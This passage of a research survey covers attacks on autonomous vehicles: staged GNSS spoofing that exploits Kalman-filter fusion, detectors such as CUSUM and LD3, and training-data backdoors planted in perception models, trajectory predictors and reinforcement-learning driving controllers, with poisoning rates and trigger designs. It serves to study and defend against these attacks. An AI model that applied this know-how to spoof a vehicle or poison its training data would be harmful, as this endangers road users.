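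In the windows where it failed, the deviation grew exponentially until the filter rejected the LiDAR positions and followed GNSS. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. Of the four possible causes they tested, two stood out. High uncertainty in the filter's estimate at the start of the window was associated with about 21 times the odds of a take-over, and high uncertainty in the LiDAR positions during the window with about 12 times.

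An attacker outside the car cannot observe these uncertainties. FusionRipper therefore begins with a small constant offset and waits until the car drifts noticeably within its lane, which suggests that the filter has become vulnerable. It then increases the offset exponentially. On the Apollo recording, the two stages together drove the car off the road in 98% of attempts, compared with 14% for the constant offset alone and 10% for the exponential stage alone.

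*The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the attack to compare it with its own. The table gives success rates from both studies. The original study counted an attempt as a success if the deviation reached the required size during an attack of up to two minutes.

| Test of FusionRipper | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Best settings for each of six recordings, lowest result | 97% | 91.3% |
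| Settings tuned on other recordings, average | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Three times the expected errors, Apollo recording | 84.3% | 74.2% |
| Re-run by Zhang and colleagues with added errors | 59.5% | 45.5% |
| Random false positions instead of FusionRipper | 3.7% | 0.2% |

The first row overstates what an attacker could expect, because the best settings differed between recordings and were known only afterwards. The second row is more realistic, but it assumes that the attacker can practise on the same model of car. The re-run also modelled delays in the attacker's reaction. Its much lower rates suggest that the attack depends heavily on timing and accuracy, although other differences between the two set-ups may have contributed.

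Most of the original evidence comes from recorded drives, in which the sensor readings stay the same even if an attack would have changed the car's steering. Shen and colleagues calculated how Apollo's steering would change the later readings, and the attack's success rates on the Apollo recording hardly fell. In a driving simulator, the attack made a car running the complete Apollo system hit a road barrier and a stop sign. They did not attack a real car because of the cost and the legal restrictions on spoofing.

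It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond Apollo. FusionRipper succeeded every time against two other fusion systems, but those had errors of more than a metre even without an attack. Random false positions also drove the car off the road in over 95% of attempts against them. No other production-grade system was publicly available for testing. The underlying weakness could be widespread, since 14 of 18 recent robotics papers on fusion-based localisation used a Kalman filter.

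### The effect of speed, and tests on real vehicles

Shen and colleagues found no significant link between the inertial readings and take-overs. Zhang and colleagues argue that this finding understates the effect of the vehicle's motion. In their simulations without sensor noise, acceleration increased the filter's weighting of GNSS, and the same false offset moved the estimate further at higher speeds. However, their filter received equal numbers of GNSS and LiDAR readings, so LiDAR had less opportunity to correct errors than in the original Apollo tests.

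They designed an attack that starts when the car accelerates or cruises at speed. This attack achieved success rates of 82% and 73.5% under the conditions that reduced FusionRipper's to 59.5% and 45.5%. It took 16.6 seconds on average to drive the car off the road, compared with 20.2 seconds for FusionRipper, and its timing varied much less.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a real vehicle running Apollo on a new road not yet open to the public. The vehicle hit the kerb both on a straight stretch and in a turn, which confirms that a false position can pass through planning and control to the wheels. However, the researchers inserted the false readings in software instead of transmitting them. The vehicle also travelled at only 1–4 metres per second, so they did not test the finding about high speeds.

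Shen and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations that radio spoofing works on cars, including Teslas, but none of these attacked a fusion system like Apollo's. For spoofing in the field, they cite an investigation that counted 9,883 events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia since 2016. Those figures show that spoofing happens outside laboratories, but they do not measure how often it disrupts road traffic.

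### False LiDAR and inertial readings

Attackers can also misplace a vehicle through sensors other than GNSS. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces how false LiDAR signals can distort a vehicle's estimate of its own motion, then its position and planned path, until the vehicle leaves the road. These attacks target localisation rather than object detection. *WIP: Understanding the Mechanisms Behind NDT-Based Localization Vulnerabilities in Autonomous Driving* (Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) examines a common method of matching scans to a map and finds that it relies mainly on structures close to the vehicle, which makes it vulnerable to gradual manipulation.

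Sound can disturb some inertial sensors. *SoK* describes how, if sensor fusion relies mainly on the inertial unit, false inertial readings can lead to a planning error and, in some situations, a collision. This matters for defence because many spoofing detectors use inertial data as their reference, usually assuming that nobody can tamper with it because it travels over a wire inside the vehicle.

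Visual localisation estimates position from camera images. According to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026), methods that track visual features accumulate errors over long drives and work poorly in low light, glare or rain. Matching images to a map avoids the accumulated error but can fail when the weather or season changes. A camera can therefore help to check GNSS, but it is not always reliable enough to replace it.

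### Comparing GNSS with the vehicle's motion

The most direct defence would be to authenticate the satellite signals. Europe's Galileo system now offers this, but Aldeen and colleagues note that most deployed autonomous vehicles have older receivers that cannot use it. Even with authentication, an attacker could still replay genuine signals.

A vehicle can instead check whether its GNSS positions agree with its own motion. One widely used detector, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), adds up small disagreements that would each pass the chi-squared test:

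Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + |rᵢ| − b).

Here rᵢ is the disagreement at reading i, and b is an allowance for normal noise. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. With an allowance of 0.3 m, a constant disagreement of 0.5 m adds 0.2 m to S at each reading, so S would pass a threshold of 1 m on the sixth reading.

CUSUM performed poorly in *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* (Wang, Hong and Ban, 2022), although it should suit gradual drift. The paper simulated the drives of 53 cars in Seattle, using GNSS and inertial data but no LiDAR. The attack was a simplified FusionRipper, without the stage that waits for a vulnerable moment. CUSUM found only 22% of the false readings, and 70% of its alarms were wrong. It compared GNSS with a prediction that earlier false readings had corrupted, so the difference between them stayed small.

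A more detailed model of the vehicle's motion may not solve this. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested SAVIOR, a detector that predicts motion from physical laws, against FusionRipper and found that it did only slightly better than random guessing. They suspect that a car's motion on real roads is too hard to predict to within the metre or two that matters here. SAVIOR had worked well on small robotic vehicles such as drones, where the attacks aimed for deviations of 5–10 metres.

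### Checking the lane with a camera

Shen, Luo and colleagues had more success with lane detection, which many cars already use to stay in their lane. Their defence, LD3, calculates the car's distance from the lane centre once from the fused position and once from the camera's view of the lane markings, then applies CUSUM to the difference. On 562 attack traces, LD3 detected every attack without a false alarm, on average before the car had moved half a metre off centre. It used the same formula as the Seattle experiment, but compared the fused position with a source that GNSS spoofing could not alter.

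Even after detection, more than 75% of attacks on one highway recording still reached their goal before the car stopped if its only response was to brake. LD3 instead keeps combining the fused position with the camera's, giving less weight to whichever has recently deviated more from the lane centre. With this method, no attack reached its goal, and only four of the 562 pushed the car over a lane line before it stopped.

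The perfect detection score needs some caution because the researchers added the calculated deviation to lane positions from normal driving instead of recording new camera images under attack. They also tried a range of thresholds on these traces, so the result shows that a suitable threshold existed, not that an engineer could choose it in advance for every road. In a car-park test, LD3 stopped a research vehicle about the size of a small car within 10 cm of the lane centre. The vehicle travelled at no more than 4 metres per second, and the researchers again inserted the false positions in software.

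LD3 also needs visible lane markings. This was a small problem in the original FusionRipper data, where only 15 of 1,813 starting points led to a successful attack on a stretch without markings. An attacker might also deceive the camera, for instance with patterns on the road, but would have to coordinate this with a take-over whose time and place are hard to predict. Even when the defence succeeds, the car stops in its lane, which can be dangerous on a highway.

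Aldeen and colleagues use camera images to check manoeuvres instead of distances. Their vision-language model, which processes images and text together, uses camera and motion-sensor data to infer whether the car is turning, stopping or going straight. The system raises an alarm if the GNSS track implies a different manoeuvre. They tested it on recordings from public roads in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, with simulated spoofing. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 94–95%. It correctly classified every false turn and every case in which GNSS showed a stationary car as moving. Where GNSS showed a moving car as stationary, its accuracy was 88–93%. Slow drift within a lane is outside its scope because both sources indicate the same manoeuvre, so the method complements LD3 rather than replacing it.

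### Trusted roadside measurements

Wang and colleagues use roadside units as their independent reference. Each unit broadcasts its coordinates over an encrypted channel, and the vehicle uses the radio signal to estimate its distance from the unit. The vehicle combines several of these distances with its own movement to calculate its position without GNSS. Between units, it uses inertial data to extrapolate from the last such position.

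An Isolation Forest, the same kind of anomaly detector that Wang used on queue estimates, then compares each GNSS reading with the roadside-based position. After an alarm, the vehicle ignores GNSS and resets its filter to the roadside-based position, which also removes the error that built up before detection.

The table shows the results for gradual drift in the Seattle simulation. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of false readings the detector found. GNSS readings arrived once per second, so the delay is roughly in seconds.

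| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Readings missed before first alarm | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared test | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 3 | 5.69 m |
| CUSUM | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 14 | 4.58 m |
| One-class SVM, no roadside data | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 4 | 5.01 m |
| One-class SVM with roadside data | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 2 | 0.36 m |
| Isolation Forest with roadside data | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 2 | 0.42 m |

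Adding independent roadside data to the one-class SVM raised its F1 score from 0.48 to 0.72, and then replacing the SVM with an Isolation Forest raised the score only to 0.78. The data therefore mattered more than the choice of algorithm. All five detectors flagged a sudden, constant offset of 4 metres at the first false reading, which confirms that drift is harder to detect. On real trajectories from 15 cars and trucks, with simulated sensors and spoofing, the Isolation Forest's recall for drift fell to 0.67, and it missed six readings before the first alarm.

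Performance also depends on the spacing of the roadside units. Each simulated unit had a range of 500 metres, so units 1 km apart covered a road almost continuously, and the F1 score for drift was 0.83. The score fell to 0.78 at 1.5 km and 0.62 at 2 km because vehicles had to rely on inertial data for longer. Even the lowest score was better than those of the detectors without roadside data, but few road networks are likely to have a unit every 2 km.

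The experiment assumed that both the roadside and inertial data were genuine. Encryption can protect a message in transit, but it does not help if an attacker controls the roadside unit that sends it. The method therefore shifts part of the security problem from the satellites to the road authority, which can inspect and repair its own equipment.

### Could an attacker poison the training data?

Learned detectors are open to true data poisoning because they need examples of normal driving to train on. Wang and colleagues trained their Isolation Forest on drives without spoofing. They suggest that an operator could also use historical data that might contain attacks, but their experiments do not show how well the detector would then work.

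*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) also relies on clean datasets to calculate the mean and standard deviation of normal uncertainty. As a simplified example of contamination, suppose that the difference between GNSS and a reference position averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and that the detector raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the mean, or 1.5 m. If 5% of the training readings carried a false offset of 3 m, the alarm threshold would rise to about 2.6 m. A deviation large enough to take a car into the oncoming lane on an ordinary road could then pass as normal.

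This is a calculation rather than an observed attack. None of the experiments described here poisons a GNSS anomaly detector, a learned localisation model or a place-recognition model, which identifies a location from an image or scan. The survey by Wang and colleagues introduces training-time attacks on vehicles with an example from traffic-sign recognition. The evidence on false positions is therefore much stronger for attacks on running systems than for attacks on training.

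An undetected drift could still enter the training data through stored logs, like the false messages in the signal-controller example. Filtering the logs with the same detector would not help, since it has already missed the attack. Before training, the operator would need to compare the stored drives with lane markings or roadside positions.

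## Camera and LiDAR data: hidden triggers in perception models

Developers train perception models on large labelled collections of camera images and LiDAR scans, which many people handle. Researchers have therefore studied training-time attacks on perception much more closely than those on localisation. Most of these perception attacks plant a backdoor.

### From the recording to the car

Perception data usually come from a fleet of vehicles that record ordinary drives. Annotators then add labels, such as a box around each car or a class for every pixel. Developers often add public datasets, and many build on a pretrained encoder, a network that another organisation has trained to extract features from images. The finished model ships with the rest of the car's software, and wireless updates may change it later.

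| Stage | Who could interfere | What they could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet recording | Anyone who can place an object in the fleet's view | The scene, but not its labels |
| Annotation | Annotators, contractors and people who handle their files | Mainly the labels |
| Public dataset | Contributors, maintainers and hosts of copies | Scenes and labels |
| Pretrained encoder | Its publisher, or someone who replaces the download | The encoder's weights |
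| Training | An outside training provider | Data, weights and training procedure |
| Deployed model | A software supplier, or an intruder in the update system | The whole model |

Researchers disagree about who can realistically change labels. Parsons and Li (2026) argue in *Mirage* that outsiders rarely can, because companies that label their own recordings control the process tightly, and those that use crowd workers or contractors review the results. On their account, a realistic attacker could alter only the scene. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) instead assume in *MOBA* that an attacker edits both scenes and labels in a public dataset and releases the altered copy. Each assumption may fit some developers, but neither paper measures how many false labels a review would catch.

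A pretrained encoder exposes developers to any poisoning in training data they have never seen. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) points out that weaknesses in a shared encoder spread to every system built on it, which can include planning and world models. At the last stage, an attacker who controlled an update could replace the perception model without poisoning anything. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi et al., 2025) describes how wireless updates and outsourced applications increase a vehicle's exposure to attack.

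### How a model learns a backdoor

In the usual method, the attacker adds a trigger to a small share of the training samples and gives them a wrong answer. Training then solves

minimise over θ: Σ_clean ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + Σ_poisoned ℓ(f_θ(T(x)), y*),

where f_θ is the model, ℓ measures its error, y is the correct answer, T adds the trigger and y* is the attacker's answer.

Suppose 1% of the training images carry the trigger and a false label. A model that did not use the trigger would fail to predict the labels of those images. Learning the trigger removes this error and adds almost none on clean images, because they do not contain it. The trigger may also be easier to learn than a real object, since it looks similar each time and always has the same label.

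Researchers judge the result by two measures:

attack success rate = triggered inputs that receive the attacker's answer / all triggered inputs tested

clean accuracy = ordinary inputs that receive the correct answer / all ordinary inputs tested.

A successful backdoor has a high attack success rate and leaves accuracy on clean inputs close to that of an unpoisoned model. A large object stuck over a road sign might make any classifier fail, so researchers should also test the same triggered inputs on a model trained on clean data and compare the success rates.

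### Backdoors in sign and lane recognition

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an early backdoor for traffic signs. The network classified stop signs with a small sticker on them as speed-limit signs, while its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. The attacker was a dishonest training provider who controlled both the training procedure and the data.

Gu and colleagues also found that the backdoor persisted after they retrained the US network to recognise Swedish signs, with the trigger reducing accuracy by 25% on average. A developer who downloads a network and adapts it to another country's signs could therefore inherit a backdoor even if the local data contains no poisoned examples.

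Some attacks on sign recognition use no trigger. *Poisoning and Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes crafted training samples that lower a recogniser's overall accuracy.

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports the first physical backdoor against lane detection, with tests on large datasets and real vehicles. On the road, however, a trigger's appearance changes with viewpoint, weather and light. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed an irregular trigger, resembling ordinary dirt, to work despite these changes. They report an average gain of 25.15% in attack success rate over earlier methods. But with such a flexible trigger, real dirt might activate the backdoor by accident and alert the developer.

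### Segmentation: changing what each pixel means

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel in an image a class, such as road, car or person. Earlier segmentation backdoors mainly made objects disappear into the background. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of errors with a framework called BadSeg. They assume an attacker who cannot see the victim's model but can alter some of its training images and labels.

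BadSeg trains a stand-in model on similar data and uses it to choose the trigger and the classes to confuse. For each class i, it averages the stand-in's internal features over the pixels of that class, which gives a centre μᵢ. The distance

d(i, j) = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖

measures how differently the model represents classes i and j. Pairs that are close together generally need less poisoning. Car and road were the second-closest pair, although a person would never confuse them, perhaps because cars nearly always appear against a road.

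The table gives results for one network, ConvNeXt-T, on BDD100K, a driving dataset with 10,000 images labelled for segmentation. Success is the share of targeted pixels that the network assigned to the class the attacker chose.

| Attack | Example | Success with 5% of images poisoned | Success with 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object to object | Car becomes person | 89% | 94% |
| Object to background | Car becomes road | 88% | 94% |
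| Background to object | Road becomes car | 93% | 98% |
| Background to background | Pavement becomes road | 90% | 93% |
| Single instance | Only the car with the trigger becomes road | 85% | 91% |
| Conditional | A car with the trigger becomes road only if it is red | 86% | 92% |

The paper's headline figures match the 20% column, which implies a great deal of access to the training data. In Cityscapes, the study's other driving dataset, 20% would be 595 of the 2,975 training images, and even 5% would be about 149.

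The attack worked on all seven models in the study. The first four attack types succeeded 91–98% of the time on two older networks, PSPNet and DeepLabV3. Across all six types, the success rates on three transformer networks were 89–98%. The last model, a version of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), outlines whatever object a user indicates but does not classify it. The researchers therefore trained it to distort, erase or invent outlines, which worked about 91% of the time. They tested SAM on pictures of laboratory vessels, so that result has little direct bearing on driving.

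The study measures clean accuracy by mean intersection over union, which divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and true areas of each class by the number in either, then averages over the classes. ConvNeXt-T scored 0.632 with clean training and 0.626–0.631 after the first four attacks, but PSPNet fell from 0.589 to as low as 0.491. A developer would have good reason to investigate a loss of almost 0.1, although Zhang and colleagues call the poisoned models' accuracy comparable to that of the clean ones.

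Success also depended on the class under attack. When road was the target class, the attack changed 94% of car pixels, 75% of person pixels, 41% of motorcycle pixels and only 1% of train pixels. The researchers attribute the failure on trains to their rarity in the dataset. These percentages do not measure how often a whole object vanished, and a planner might still brake for the few car pixels that remained.

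Poisoned images are hard to detect because they differ only slightly from the originals, but their wrong labels are much easier to spot. Anyone who opened a poisoned sample from the car-to-road attack would see a car marked as road. The paper's measures of stealth miss this because they compare only the images. The attacker therefore needs either a developer who reviews labels poorly or access to the data after the review.

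### Why six defences struggled

Zhang and colleagues also tested six defences, most of which other researchers had designed for image classifiers. Three of them (fine-tuning, pruning and anti-backdoor learning) try to remove the backdoor, and the other three try to detect poisoned images. In the table, recall is the share of poisoned images that a detector found.

| Defence | Method | Result against BadSeg |
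|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Continue training on clean data | Success fell to 49–58% with the largest clean set |
| Pruning | Disable the least active channels in the final layer | Success stayed at 89–98% |
| Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) | Use training errors to separate suspicious samples, then retrain | Success stayed at 78–91%, and clean accuracy fell |
| STRIP | Disturb each image and look for predictions that change too little | Recall of 4–11% |
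| TeCo | Compare how well predictions survive 15 kinds of image damage | Recall of 12–38% at the most sensitive setting |
| Beatrix | Look for unusual correlations among internal features | Recall of 1–8%, or up to 55% when focused on cars |

Fine-tuning helped most, but only with enough clean data. Using 1% clean data hardly reduced the attack's success, while 5% cut it to 61–72% and 10% cut it to about half. The experiment stopped at 10% and ten training passes, so more data or longer training might help further. The developer must first know which data are clean, which again requires tracing where they came from.

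Pruning is based on the assumption that a backdoor sits in channels that clean images rarely use. The researchers suspect that segmentation spreads the trigger's effect over many channels and locations. They disabled at most 10% of the channels in one layer, so more aggressive pruning might still work.

The three detectors have a different problem because they were designed for classifiers, which give one answer per image, whereas a segmentation model gives one for every pixel. To adapt STRIP, for example, the researchers combined the pixel scores into a single score for the image, which can hide a small local change. Beatrix did best on the pavement-to-road attack, which affects large background areas. The adapted detectors failed in these tests, but a detector that examined each region separately might do better.

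None of the six defences checks the labels against an independent source. A developer could take a model trained on separate data, run it on the training images, and review every place where it detects a car but the label is road. That should expose many of BadSeg's false labels, but it would not help against poisoning that leaves the labels correct.

### A LiDAR backdoor with correct labels

Parsons and Li designed the Mirage attack to leave every label unchanged. It targets 3D object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a LiDAR scan and name its class. The attacker adds a dense cluster of points to some cars in the training scans, and the detector learns to treat the cluster as evidence of a car, much as the traffic-light classifier learned to rely on billboards. The attacker later places the cluster on pedestrians and cyclists.

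The researchers poisoned 16 of the 3,260 training scans (0.5%) in KITTI, a public driving dataset. They then placed the trigger on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists. As a control, they repeated the process with a random cluster of the same size and number of points. The table shows results for two detectors, averaged over pedestrians and cyclists.

| Detector and trigger | Reported as a car | Not detected | Total disrupted | Change in clean precision |
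|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, optimised | 73% | 26% | 99% | −6.1 points |
| PointPillars, random | 42% | 58% | 100% | −7.7 points |
| SECOND, optimised | 47.5% | 27% | 74.5% | −5.3 points |
| SECOND, random | 56.5% | 27.5% | 84% | −6.0 points |

On PointPillars, optimising the trigger made the detector much more likely to report a car, but the optimised and unoptimised triggers both disrupted almost every detection. The added points may hide a pedestrian even if the detector has not been poisoned, and the main comparison does not test an unpoisoned detector on the same triggered objects. In further tests, the share of objects reported as cars rose with the poisoning rate, while total disruption varied much less. This suggests that poisoning mainly trained the detector to report triggered objects as cars, and that the disappearances were due more to the added points.

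The explanation for the loss of clean precision has a similar gap. Parsons and Li attribute nearly all of the loss to the extra training, because the random trigger caused a slightly larger one. But both detectors were trained on poisoned scans, so a detector given the same extra training on clean scans would have been a better control.

The results for SECOND are weaker than they look. The researchers poisoned 10% of the scans and counted a false car as a success if it appeared within 5 metres of the trigger, compared with 3 metres for PointPillars. The random trigger still produced more false cars than the optimised one. The optimised trigger did better only when they counted just the confident detections, with 25.5% against 8% for the random trigger.

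Mirage has only been simulated, and each result comes from a single training run. The software adds points to a recorded scan, whereas a real object would also block the laser from reaching anything behind it. The simulated cluster is wider than a pedestrian, so a physical version might be hard to carry unnoticed.

The paper analyses defences but does not test them. Software that removes unusual points might delete the trigger, but it could also delete the few points that represent a distant pedestrian or cyclist. Searching the training scans for unusually bright clusters would raise many false alarms, because ordinary road signs also produce such clusters.

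### Fooling a model without touching its training

A physical adversarial attack is a form of decision-time falsification that can fool a perception model without a backdoor. The attacker places a sticker, patch or light pattern in the scene to exploit errors that a normally trained model already makes. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) showed that altered road signs could make standard classifiers report a class of the attacker's choice. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, note that most research on adversarial attacks remains digital, but the physical examples are varied. Gupta and Passerone cite one in which reflected sunlight made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h, and another in which patches on signs take effect only under a car's headlights.

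An attacker can cause some failures without knowing the particular model. In University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers projected a repeated pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A two-camera perception system then underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models, and warn that ordinary striped objects such as fences can cause the same error by accident.

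Anyone able to put a trigger on a car or sign could put an adversarial patch there instead, without tampering with any data. A backdoor is therefore worth the extra effort only if it works more reliably or attracts less attention than a patch. Gu and colleagues argue that it can attract less attention, because the attacker freely chooses the trigger and then trains the model to respond to it, while an adversarial patch must be designed to fool the existing model.

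The two kinds of attack also need different defences. The Florida researchers changed the depth-estimation software to handle repeated patterns, which should help whether the patterns come from an attacker or from an ordinary object such as a fence. There is no such general fix for a backdoor whose trigger the developer does not know. Comparing the model with one trained on separate data can help distinguish the two attacks, since the second model should not share the backdoor. The comparison is not conclusive, because some adversarial patches also work on several models.

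### Distance, weather and repeated frames

Zhang and colleagues discuss how someone might place BadSeg's triggers on a street but did not test this. Chaturvedi and colleagues provide better physical evidence for LiDAR. They poisoned 15% of the KITTI training data with a simulated trigger and changed the labels to shrink the boxes around triggered vehicles. They then attached a real trigger to a vehicle and recorded about 500 pairs of camera images and LiDAR scans outdoors, at various distances and angles.

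The attack succeeded 90–94% of the time on three LiDAR detectors. Two earlier attacks, rebuilt with a similar trigger, succeeded 34–50% of the time. The new attack simulated more accurately how a surface reflects laser light at different angles and distances. A trigger that works in edited scans may therefore fail on the road unless the attacker models the sensor well.

The meaning of "success" is unclear in these results. The paper defines it as the proportion by which the boxes shrink, but several rates, including 93.87% and 79.59%, correspond to whole numbers out of 49 (46 and 39). They may therefore be the share of successful attempts in a test with far fewer than 500 samples. For rain, the paper calculates how a wet surface would reflect light. Rain and fog also degrade the scan, which could weaken the trigger too.

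None of these success rates measures what happens over a sequence of frames. A vehicle tracks objects over time, so it may still account for a car that its detector briefly misses. If a detector missed a triggered car in 90% of frames and each miss were independent, the chance of missing it ten times in a row would be about 35%. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because the same trigger stays in view from nearly the same angle, so the true figure could be much higher. Measuring it would require a test on continuous driving with the tracker running.

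### When camera and LiDAR disagree

A second sensor helped protect localisation, but whether it protects perception depends largely on how the system combines the two sensors. Chaturvedi and colleagues also attacked MVX-Net, a single model that takes both camera images and LiDAR scans. They added the trigger only to the LiDAR training data, yet the attack's success rate was 95.91%. *BadFusion* (2024) describes the reverse, in which a trigger in the camera image misleads a model that also uses LiDAR.

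A camera-LiDAR fusion model trains on one set of labels for both sensors. If a car with the trigger is labeled as tiny, the model can reduce its training error by following the trigger and ignoring the other sensor. An attacker can therefore choose which sensor to exploit.

Separate camera and LiDAR detectors would provide a stronger check if the vehicle compared their outputs and slowed down when they disagreed. With an edited dataset like the one in the MVX-Net test, the camera images would contain nothing that correlates with the false labels, so the camera detector could not learn the trigger. An object placed in front of the recording fleet is harder to guard against because both sensors may record it. Agreement between the detectors also does not prove that an object is real. Gupta and Passerone describe a decision-time attack that deceived several models combining the two sensors by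 placing false LiDAR points where they were consistent with the camera image.

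## Driving logs: hidden triggers in prediction and control models

A vehicle uses a perception model to detect what is around it. It must also predict what will happen next and decide how to respond, and developers increasingly train models for both tasks on driving logs. A log may contain camera video, the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and the recording car's own steering, throttle and braking. An attacker who alters these logs can plant a backdoor in the prediction or control model even if the perception model is sound.

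### What models learn from driving logs

A trajectory predictor forecasts where other road users will go over the next few seconds, based on their recent movements. In training, the correct answer is what each road user did next in the log.

A driving policy turns the car's observations into steering and throttle commands. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns to maximise a total reward,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

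where rₜ is the reward at step t, for instance for progress along the road, and γ (at most 1) gives later rewards less weight. The policy usually learns by trying out actions in a simulator. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed set of recorded observations, actions and rewards, so anyone who can alter those records can make a dangerous action look like a good one.

A video world model takes the last few camera frames and generates the frames that might follow. A planner can use the model's internal representation of that future to choose a path.

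Trajectory predictors were an early target. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) classifies the possible triggers and finds that standard performance measures do not reveal the attack. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) describes triggers disguised as realistic driving and reports that existing defences had little effect against them. If a backdoor makes the predictor wrongly expect a car to stay in its lane, the planner may leave that car no room to merge.

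### A congestion controller that causes congestion

In dense traffic, small differences in speed can grow into stop-and-go waves without any accident or bottleneck. A single automated car can smooth out these waves by adjusting its speed. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in a reinforcement-learning controller for such a car.

They tested it in the traffic simulator SUMO, on a 230-metre ring road with 21 vehicles. The controller's inputs were the movements of its own car and the vehicle ahead. Without a backdoor, it removed the waves in about 50 seconds and kept traffic moving at a nearly uniform 3.8 metres per second.

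To plant a backdoor, the researchers ran the clean controller and recorded 80,000 pairs of observations and actions. They then added 800 pairs that matched particular combinations of speeds and spacing with a harmful action, and retrained the controller on the combined data. The attacker in this scenario supplies the finished controller to the user, and therefore needs control of the model as well as the data.

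In the congestion attack, the driver ahead creates the trigger by slowing slightly, and the poisoned controller responds by braking sharply and then accelerating. In the simulation, stop-and-go waves returned about 25 seconds later and some vehicles came to a halt. The clean controller accelerated gently in the same situation and caused no congestion.

The second backdoor makes the car hit the vehicle in front. Wang and colleagues call this an insurance attack, because many countries blame the driver behind for such a collision. When the attacker, driving in front, slows down at close range, the controller accelerates instead of braking. The gap keeps shrinking, so the trigger stays active until the crash. The attack worked in all 20 simulations with different starting conditions. When the researchers repeated the manoeuvre with the clean controller, it braked in time. They also produced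 a crash on a two-lane ring.

The backdoor hardly affected ordinary driving. Without the trigger, the controller's total reward on the single-lane ring was 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean version, and the largest loss in any test was about 1%.

The study does not report how often other drivers would activate the backdoor by accident. The researchers chose triggers within the normal range of the traffic data so that a test for outliers would not flag them, but this also makes accidental activation more likely. In the two-lane crash, both speeds and the gap were 15–24% below the centre of the trigger region, which suggests that the controller responds to a fairly wide range of situations.

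Wang and colleagues also derive a bound on the number of samples needed to describe the trigger region, and this bound does not grow with the complexity of the traffic system. However, it concerns only how accurately the attacker can estimate quantities such as reaction times and safe distances, not how many poisoned samples a larger controller would need to learn the backdoor.

Other researchers have extended the idea to more driving tasks. In *Don't Watch Me* (2022), an apparently normal vehicle activates the backdoor by the way it drives. The attack succeeded more than 98.5% of the time and changed ordinary performance by less than 3.1%. *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023) uses driving behaviour to trigger a backdoor in learned traffic signal controllers.

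### Several vehicles as one trigger

A trigger that depends on one vehicle's behaviour may occur often in normal traffic. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses coordinated movements of two vehicles as triggers, such as passing the victim on both sides at the same time. The poisoned policy then suddenly turns left or brakes.

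They define each movement in temporal logic, a formal language for stating when something must happen. F[a,b] means "at some moment between times a and b", and G[a,b] means "at every moment between a and b". For a vehicle and a region R of the road, this gives three basic statements:

- **Reach:** F[a,b](vehicle in R)
- **Stay:** G[a,b](vehicle in R)
- **Avoid:** G[a,b](vehicle not in R)

Joining statements with ∧ ("and") describes a coordinated movement. Two cars that must both get ahead of the victim within the same period satisfy

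F[a,b](car 1 in R₁) ∧ F[a,b](car 2 in R₂).

Software can also score how well a simulated drive fits the statement. In the usual scoring method, F takes the highest score over time, G takes the lowest, and ∧ takes the lower of the two scores it joins. Suppose each score is a car's distance in metres from the edge of its region, positive inside and negative outside. If car 1 gets 1 metre inside its region but car 2 never comes closer than 6 metres to its own, the combined score is −6 and the movement does not count as the trigger.

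The researchers give the attacking cars simple rules for following lanes, overtaking and braking, so the cars' movements look natural. If a simulated drive scores zero or less, the researchers change the cars' starting positions and speeds and try again.

To create the poisoned records, Chen and colleagues run these drives in the simulator and record what the victim observes. They then replace the victim's correct action with the dangerous one and alter its reward. The poisoned records make up 10% of the training data in the main experiments.

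### Why the attack needs near misses

A policy trained only on the trigger also reacted to similar traffic. When one car passes the victim instead of two, the sensor readings are similar, so the policy tends to give the same response. Chen and colleagues corrected this by adding an equal number of records that resemble the trigger but have clearly negative scores and keep the correct action. The 10% therefore covers only about half of the records the attacker has to supply.

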